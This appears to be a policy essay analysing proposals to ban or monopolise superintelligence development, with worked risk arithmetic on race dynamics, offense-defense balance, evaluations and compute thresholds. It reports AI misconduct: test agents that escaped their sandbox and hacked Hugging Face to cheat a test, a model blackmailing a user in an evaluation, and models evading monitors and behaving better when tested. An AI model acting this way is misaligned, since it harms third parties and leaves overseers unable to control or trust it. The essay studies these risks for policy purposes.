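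Resilience doesn't stop a project that ignores everyone, but the hope is that people will survive whatever it does. That seems reasonable if the project takes down banks or power stations, which engineers can repair, but much less so if it releases a pathogen or its AI keeps outwitting the people making repairs. The newsletter's essay argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. Even so, it grants that swarms of AI agents taking over the entire internet is "not obviously outside the realm of possibility", and it calls for security experts to study the danger.

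Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) says who would stop such a project, but its answer weakens the case for openness. It opposes any ban, arguing that research would move to China, rogue states and criminals. It then says the only viable safeguard against a "bad" superintelligence is a "good" one, which could neutralise rogue AIs and enforce global standards. This would be a guardian AI, and somebody would have to decide whose AI was the good one.

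### Countries that expect to be shut out

China's government has objected to an AI monopoly for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

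Amodei's chip-sharing coalition of democracies is very close to what the Initiative condemns. To Beijing, his later plan to negotiate while keeping the export controls could easily look like a request to stay in second place until the leader felt safe. The complaint is self-interested, since a country that is behind has the most to gain from a rule against monopolies. It also comes from a government that tolerates few checks on its own power. But the monopoly would also exclude countries that have threatened no one.

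Chinese opposition to a monopoly doesn't depend on thinking AI is safe. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Yudkowsky could agree with much of that. A Chinese official who believed it would have strong reasons both to want unsafe projects stopped and to oppose giving Washington the power to stop them.

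India is more concerned with getting access to AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. The American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's treaty would have power over Indian companies too, and India would find Chinese inspectors hard to accept because Indian soldiers died fighting Chinese troops on the border in 2020. India could reasonably ask why two richer countries' fear of each other should make it give up a technology it has barely begun to develop.

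These governments also have to say who would stop a reckless project. China's Initiative supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, which would at least give India and Brazil a voice. But if a project defied that institution, the UN could authorise force only through the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The Council could act against a laboratory in a small country without powerful allies, but not against an American or Chinese project unless that project's own government agreed.

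## Whether one unsafe project is enough for catastrophe

The case for stopping every rival depends on a factual claim, that one unsafe project can do irreversible harm however well everyone else is defended. Scher and colleagues write that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". Advocates of resilience doubt this, because they expect people with good defences to survive other people's bad AI. If they are right, the world may not need to ban every rival, but if Scher and colleagues are right, a ban that misses a single project may fail.

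A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects were probably nowhere near AGI. But even careful teams make mistakes, and the least cautious team may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If twenty teams each consider launching an unsafe system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will launch.

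### A worked example

In a made-up example, twenty independent projects each have a 2% chance per year of producing an AI that will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. Containment means that other people, probably using their own AI, stop the dangerous one before it does irreversible harm.

If twenty projects each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.98^20, or about 67%. That leaves about a 33% chance of catastrophe if nobody can contain a failure. A ban that closed eighteen of the projects would cut this to about 4%. So would defences that contained 90% of failures, because each project's risk would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

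| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty projects, no containment | 33% | 98% |
| Two projects, no containment | 4% | 33% |
| Twenty projects, 90% containment | 4% | 33% |
| Two projects, 90% containment | 0.4% | 4% |

A supporter of a ban and a supporter of open development could agree on everything in this example except the 90%. Someone who thinks defenders would contain 99% of failures can leave all twenty projects running, with a 0.4% risk of catastrophe a year. But if nobody can contain a superintelligence, there have to be fewer projects, and even two may be too many, since they would carry a 33% chance of catastrophe per decade.

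Both remedies could work less well than the table suggests. If AI improves faster than the defences and containment falls to 50%, the yearly risk with twenty projects rises to 18%. If inspectors enforcing a ban miss two secret projects, four remain and the risk is about 8%. It would probably be higher, because developers who hide from inspectors are unlikely to be the most careful.

The projects may also fail together, because developers copy one another's methods and their systems could share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all twenty fail in a given year or none do. The chance of any failure is then only 2%, and closing eighteen projects doesn't lower it. But the defenders would face twenty failures at once, and their own AI might fail too if they had built it the same way. A guardian AI with the same flaw would carry the whole 2% risk even if it were the only project. Avoiding that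 risk would require a different design or building nothing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that in finance, only structural prevention reduces the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible.

### How a race changes the odds

The example keeps each project's risk at 2% no matter how many competitors it has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could raise that risk.

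In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

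Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds a chance ε of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and the chance of that is 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. Adding teams therefore makes each one more reckless, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won.

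Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Reducing enmity helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing, halving it cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

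Information about rivals usually raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everything, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 1 means a 70% chance of disaster. This is a problem for advocates of MAIM, who want rivals to see more of each other's projects. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity.

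More teams don't always mean more danger, either. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk of catastrophe is about 3% with two teams and 1% with five.

The model supports merging projects or making them friendlier, but it isn't evidence that one unsafe project is enough for catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it is, because nobody in the model can contain the winner's AI if it fails. They also assume that only the winner's AI matters, so a safe winner ends the danger. That would be reasonable if the winner stopped everyone else, as Yudkowsky proposes. If the other teams carried on, each could still cause its own disaster, as in the twenty-project example.

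### Can defenders keep up?

Whether one unsafe project is enough may depend on the weapon. Scher and colleagues think some AI-assisted attacks will always take fewer resources than defending against them, and suggest biological weapons as a possible case. Computer security might eventually favour defenders, but AI that can attack power stations may arrive before anyone has secured them all. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody can defend against, perhaps advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

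Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that layers of imperfect defence can add up to a strong one, unless an attacker can take over by winning in a single domain. Defenders would then have to hold every such domain. If there were five, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of holding each, they would hold all five only 59% of the time.

Barten and Martin also point out that defensive AI has to obey the law. An AI police force could act only within its own country, and only after someone had broken a law there. A rogue AI could steal money and copy itself onto other people's computers without permission. Defenders would have some advantages too, including legal access to money, public trust and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin conclude that it remains uncertain which side would have the advantage.

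The main argument that defenders would win is that they will have more computing power. A large government could run far more AI than a small breakaway group, and use it to find weaknesses before the group did. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. One possible explanation is that a little searching turns up flaws nobody has fixed, but once a defender has found and fixed nearly all of them, attackers have few left to find.

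*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked other systems while defending their own. When defence counted as successful only if the system also kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between the success of attack and defence. This is some further evidence against the idea that attackers always win, although a small test can miss a real difference. A hospital that takes months to install a security update would also defend itself less well than the contestants did.

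*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) proposes measuring the balance between attackers and defenders by dividing the effect of slightly more AI for attackers by the effect of slightly more for defenders. If attackers spending an extra million dollars on AI raised the chance of a break-in by three percentage points, and defenders spending the same amount lowered it by two, the ratio would be 1.5 and attackers would have the advantage. The ratio can rise once defenders rely on AI, because attackers can then gain by degrading that AI.

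More computing power also helps in some contests more than others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in a little over four years. The leader would have a better model by then, so it might still win a contest between hacking and patching. But designing a deadly pathogen presumably takes a fixed level of ability. Once the small project reaches that level, the leader's advantage helps only if the leader has already used it to develop vaccines, detectors or some other protection. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that knowing whether an ability will spread to models trained with little computing power doesn't settle who benefits, since one ability may help attackers and another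 defenders.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). By December the agency's tone was more urgent, and it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

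In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These totals include attacks that did not use AI. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways, such as phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a rise in reported attacks can also reflect better detection.

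Ordinary security measures would stop many of these attacks, which gives some support to the case for resilience. But people have known about those measures for years and still haven't adopted them. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old equipment across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Containment depends on the defences people have, which may be much worse than the best ones available.

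These attacks also had people behind them, so they show how well society copes with misuse, but not whether it could stop an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is closer to that case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and turned off some of the usual safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

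The Decoder reports that the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models.

OpenAI failed to contain the agents and then failed to notice that they had escaped. Its alarm went off only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the last attackers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. By then, agents in a separate test had found access keys that the attackers had left behind and used them to take over an OpenAI computing cluster. One failure had made another more likely, and the calculation that treats projects as independent leaves out this effect.

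Hugging Face did better. Its own AI helped detect the intrusion and reconstruct it in hours, which would normally have taken days. Commercial models refused to help with the reconstruction because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A rule keeping such models off the market would have slowed the defenders. But Hugging Face may also have been lucky. For unknown reasons, most of the agents, including the ones coordinating the rest, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, the day before the lockout.

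People disagree about how alarming this was. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Platformer reported. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the AI had not gone rogue, because it cheated to do something it was asked to do. Woodward is probably right about the motive, but an AI that does serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal would be enough to support the argument for a ban.

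The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to ICAEW, an accountancy body, Britain's AI Security Institute found agents attempting potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations during routine tests, and most cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. This makes it more plausible that different developers' systems share a weakness. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, argues that agents that coordinate without permission could pass bad behaviour on to later models or leave a lasting foothold inside a company. If so, stopping an attack might not contain all its effects.

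In the worked example's terms, the Hugging Face incident was a failure that outsiders contained. One success is very weak evidence that they could contain 90% of failures, since it would happen half the time even if they could contain only 50%. If incidents were independent and equally difficult, outsiders would need to contain 29 in a row to rule out a rate below 90% with 95% confidence.

Even that record wouldn't show that anyone could contain a superintelligence. Hugging Face's investigators worked from a log of the attackers' actions, and a much cleverer attacker might not leave a useful one. The incident does show that OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to confine systems far short of superintelligence. That is a bad sign for confining stronger ones, although OpenAI can fix the particular weaknesses it found. The incident doesn't show that a superintelligence would attack anyone.

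A commenter on Barten and Martin's essay thinks defensive measures could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. If so, these measures might keep people safe for months or years. That would be a good reason to invest in them, but not to let someone build a superintelligence afterwards.

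## Whether an unsafe project can be recognised in time

If one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whoever enforces the rival-project rule has to find the dangerous project before it fails. Every version of the rule short of a complete ban therefore requires inspectors to tell safe projects from unsafe ones. If they can, a rival that meets the standard may continue, much as an aircraft maker may sell a plane that passes its tests. If they can't, the enforcer must either stop every rival or allow the ones it trusts, which will probably be those run by its friends.

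### Tegmark's case for defining it later

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define its terms as carefully as a law would. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, says this was deliberate. He wants people to agree first that governments should ban unsafe superintelligence, and he would leave the wording to experts and legislators once the political will exists. He compares this to the law against child pornography, where legislators decided who counts as a child and what counts as pornography after most people had agreed that some ban was necessary.

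This is a sensible way to run a campaign, and it helps explain how people who disagree about the Statement's meaning could all sign it. But people could recognise clear cases of child pornography before any legislature settled the borderline ones. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of a safe or an unsafe superintelligence, so much more than the borderline cases will depend on the definition.

Tegmark also wants binding safety standards like those for medicines, which a company can't sell until independent experts have approved the results of clinical trials. But medical regulators know how to run a trial, and a bad drug harms only the patients who take it. Tegmark accepts that people still dispute whether a superintelligence could ever meet such a standard.

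### Training compute

The amount of computation a developer uses for training is the easiest thing to check, so MIRI's draft treaty relies on it. A government can estimate this amount without a rival's help, at least for large data centres.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats computation as a proxy for danger, though an imperfect one, since AI also improves through better data and algorithms. A limit on computation can stop a careful laboratory that exceeds it while allowing a reckless one that stays below it.

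An inspector who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have had no warning of the recent acceleration in its progress. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

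### Measured capabilities

A capability test measures how well a model can do something, such as break into computers or automate AI research. Anyone can test a model that a rival has released, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's cooperation or a successful theft. This matters because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the company's rate of progress hadn't changed.

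Even an accurate capability assessment doesn't settle whether a project is unsafe. OpenAI's assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put GPT-6.2 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model with extra safeguards. A rule based on capability alone would have blocked its release, while a rule that also considered safeguards would have needed a way to test them.

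Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities used to be reassuring. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that companies were justifying releases by arguing that their models couldn't do anything very dangerous. The tests behind that argument were already becoming too easy. Two months after researchers published the biology test set Lab-Bench, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about fixing laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show how much further its abilities go.

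A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow. Rivals also have reasons to cheat, and Finke notes that nobody has defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

### Evidence of alignment

Tests of alignment come closest to what most people mean by "unsafe", because they check whether an AI will do what its makers intend. They are also the hardest to run on a rival's AI, because an investigator would want the model itself, records of its training and logs of what it did in use. No test of the model would reveal what its owners meant to do with it.

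These tests can raise false alarms. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its makers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional user's emails that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. The researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. That is a fair way to find out what a model might do under pressure, but a government that wanted to condemn a rival's model could probably get similar behaviour from most models.

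Mistaking an unsafe project for a safe one is harder to spot than the reverse. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report warned that this could weaken the results of alignment tests. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

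Safeguards against misuse can also pass a test and fail soon afterwards. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

### Expert consensus

Experts could weigh all this evidence together, and the Future of Life Institute's statement would keep its ban in place until they broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable. Finke considers a council appointed by the treaty's members, but finds it hard to say what they should ask it. They could ask it to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the ban, but a government more worried about unemployment, or more willing to take risks, might reject the answer. The members could instead give the council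 a list of technical problems that researchers must solve before the ban is lifted, like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, though they would have to agree on the list.

Finke expects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give contradictory answers with no clear majority. The public argument in late 2026 is consistent with this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people who worry about such disasters thought one was more likely to be a few years away.

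Experts have also been wrong about things they study closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

If a project may continue only when experts agree that it is safe, a few stubborn doubters can stop any project. A few optimists can keep a project going if the rule instead requires experts to agree that it is dangerous before anyone stops it.

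### The arithmetic of a fairly good test

Suppose five of 100 projects are unsafe, and a test classifies both safe and unsafe projects correctly 90% of the time. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the unsafe projects and 9.5 of the safe ones, so about two thirds of the projects it flags will be safe. There is also a 41% chance that at least one unsafe project passes.

A second test helps with one kind of error at the expense of the other, assuming it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently:

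| Rule | Projects stopped | Share of these that are safe | Chance that an unsafe project gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 14 | 68% | 41% |
| Two tests, stop if either flags the project | 23 | 78% | 5% |
| Two tests, stop only if both flag it | 5 | 19% | 65% |

The independence is optimistic. An AI that can tell when someone is testing it might fool both tests.

The example also assumes that unsafe projects are rare, which Yudkowsky would dispute. If 95 of the 100 were unsafe, the same test would miss nine or ten of them, and it would be of little use to someone who thinks one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

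Even with only five unsafe projects, very high stakes can make the test pointless. The 86 projects that pass include, on average, 171 safe ones for every unsafe one. If a guardian AI considers a missed catastrophe more than 171 times as bad as closing a safe laboratory, then by its own reckoning it should close all 86 as well as the 14 it flagged, which is a total ban. A guardian told only to prevent extinction would very quickly reach the same conclusion. To let any project continue, it would need to give substantial weight to the medicines and other benefits that safe projects might produce.

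A false alarm is more dangerous for a state that enforces the rule by sabotage, because acting on it could start a war. But if the state ignores a real bid for superintelligence, it may lose its independence.

When a developer judges its own project, a false alarm causes it delays and lost customers, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. The developer therefore has a reason to be lenient, though companies don't always act on it. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei explains that Claude's filters have to block a significant number of harmless biology requests to keep dangerous ones from slipping through. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This strictness didn't prevent misses. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap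 in its chemical and biological filters that it had previously overlooked.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic is close to the best case for an outside judge, because it publishes long risk reports and invites people to criticise them. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that claim in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026.

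The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

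So METR could more or less vouch that the models were weak, but not that they were aligned. This is still the argument from inability that people expected to fail in 2025, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. METR had raised related doubts before. In its October 2025 review, it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't make obvious. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its "very low" estimate of the risk from automated R&D.

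More access helped somewhat. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, using interviews and data on unreleased models to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Afterwards, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

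METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but under a treaty, similar redactions would force other governments to take the inspectors' verdict on trust.

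Complete access to records isn't enough by itself either, because a search can miss incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission while assembling records for METR, an outside reviewer, so the review helped before METR had read the records. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

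### Judging a rival that lets nobody in

All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI likewise agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside leading companies. Neither a Chinese military laboratory nor the Pentagon is likely to admit evaluators from the other's country.

Without access to a rival project, a judge has to rely on estimates of its computing power, reports from spies, and any models the rival has released. These might show that the project is large, but they would show very little about whether its developers could control what they were building. METR couldn't confidently establish that even with Anthropic's internal report.

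The judge could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of danger, but hostile governments also refuse in order to protect military secrets. If 90% of unsafe projects and 60% of safe ones would turn inspectors away, a refusal would raise the chance that a project was unsafe from 5% to only about 7%.

The result would then depend mostly on who had the burden of proof. If the judge had to show that a closed project was unsafe, it could hardly ever act in time. If the project had to show that it was safe, every rival that kept inspectors out would fail, including the careful ones. The judge's allies would find it easier to let inspectors in, so they would pass more often even if their AI was no safer.

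## How preventing rivals becomes a monopoly, and whether it can be shared

An enforcer that can't tell safe AGI projects from unsafe ones must stop them all to be sure of stopping the unsafe ones. The power it needs depends on what it has promised. A police force promises to try to prevent crime, and people accept that some crimes will happen anyway. But if a guardian AI's makers promise that no unsafe AGI will ever appear, and the guardian can't tell which projects are safe, it must stop every rival project to keep that promise, which is already most of a monopoly.

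### From a guarantee to a monopoly

To keep the strict promise, the enforcer has to find every project that could succeed. It also has to be able to overpower any project that resists, including one backed by a national army, or the promise would hold only while every government chose to cooperate. Both requirements assume only that somebody will eventually hide or resist.

The enforcer has to keep preventing rival projects indefinitely. Burning all GPUs once, as in Yudkowsky's example, would only delay rivals unless the team that did it could also stop governments from rebuilding the chip factories whenever one tried. A body that can do this to every country indefinitely is a world government in at least one respect.

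It is less clear that the enforcer must have better AI than everyone else. If it could freeze the technology, today's inspectors and air forces would still be strong enough in fifty years. But if AI keeps improving somewhere, the enforcer's AI has to improve faster. Neyman's watchman AI would do that, while MIRI's treaty would try to freeze the technology by restricting research.

Exempting the enforcer from the ban is justified only if it needs AGI to enforce it. Customs officers and bombers can close a data centre without AGI, but they probably couldn't defeat a superintelligence that a hidden project had already built. This is the best reason for giving the enforcer a superintelligence of its own.

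| Requirement | Does it follow from the strict promise? | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find every project | Yes | Accepting that some will go unnoticed |
| Overpower any that resists | Yes, unless everyone always consents | Accepting that some will succeed |
| Stay ahead of later attempts | Only if AI keeps improving | Freezing chips and research |
| Be exempt from the ban | Only if enforcement requires AGI | Enforcing with people and ordinary weapons |

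An enforcer that met only the first two requirements would have a worldwide monopoly on force where AI is concerned, but it wouldn't need the most powerful AI. An enforcer that met all four would also have a monopoly on capability.

An enforcer that promises less can be much less reliable. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts to build an unsafe AGI over the next century, and the enforcer has the same independent chance of stopping each. It must be 99.99% reliable each time to have a 99% chance of stopping them all, but only 99.3% reliable to have a 50% chance. An enforcer that stopped 90% of attempts would miss about ten. That would be a respectable record if people can survive an unsafe AGI, but useless otherwise.

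### How the job grows

Keeping the same promise takes more power as AI research advances. MIRI's treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and leave runs below 10^22 alone. If the operations needed for a given ability keep falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then matching a run that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^24/3^*t* operations after *t* years. This reaches 10^22 when 3^*t* = 100, which gives *t* = log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. By then, a set of 16 H100 chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, could match the result of the forbidden run in about a week, instead of the two years it would take today.

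The threefold figure is at the low end of recent estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the yearly fall at roughly 3.5 times, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests it could be ten times or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

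| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Source | Time for a 10^24 run to become a 10^22 run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.7 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1.1 years |

The main reason to doubt these numbers is that an improvement may help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The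 transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times in small runs. At that rate, the treaty's hundredfold gap would take more than 11 years to close, rather than four. This would help a ban, because people restricted to small runs would miss many of the gains. However, the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, far fewer than is normal for a model trained with 10^22 operations, so the slow rate may not apply at the scale relevant to the treaty.

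*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what a government must do to keep the option of halting AI. As training takes less computing power, the government has to lower the legal limit and monitor smaller clusters. If developers learn to train one model across many small sites, it may need internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or spies to find the sites. It also has to restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, which means tracking researchers. If these measures fail and a single home graphics card becomes enough for training, controlling chips is probably hopeless.

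A card a tenth as fast as an H100 would need about 317 years to perform 10^24 operations. If the number of operations needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after a little over five years the card could produce that result with one year's work.

The scope of enforcement also grows from training AI to using it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore expects that once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to monitor what people run on quite small machines. An enforcer that started with a few hundred large buildings would end up inspecting offices and perhaps homes.

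Barnett, who works at MIRI, takes this as a reason to act early, while the measures are still mild. Governments could require new chips to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it. Acting early seems right if a government will eventually want a halt. It is less comforting for someone worried about the enforcer, because Barnett also notes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same machinery as halting it. A government that built this machinery for modest oversight would already have most of what it needed for a monopoly.

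### Binding the enforcer too

The simplest way to avoid a monopoly on capability is to drop the enforcers' exemption from the ban. Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would both enforce the ban and obey it. This can work as long as people can enforce the ban without superintelligence, so it depends on catching every dangerous project early. If one succeeded in secret, the enforcers would have nothing comparable to use against it.

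It also depends on states signing before any of them has what the agreement bans. Finke reports that 95 states have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which treats all its members alike, and that none of them has nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a more hopeful example. The United States and the Soviet Union both limited their defences against long-range missiles, including systems they hadn't developed yet, and the treaty lasted 30 years.

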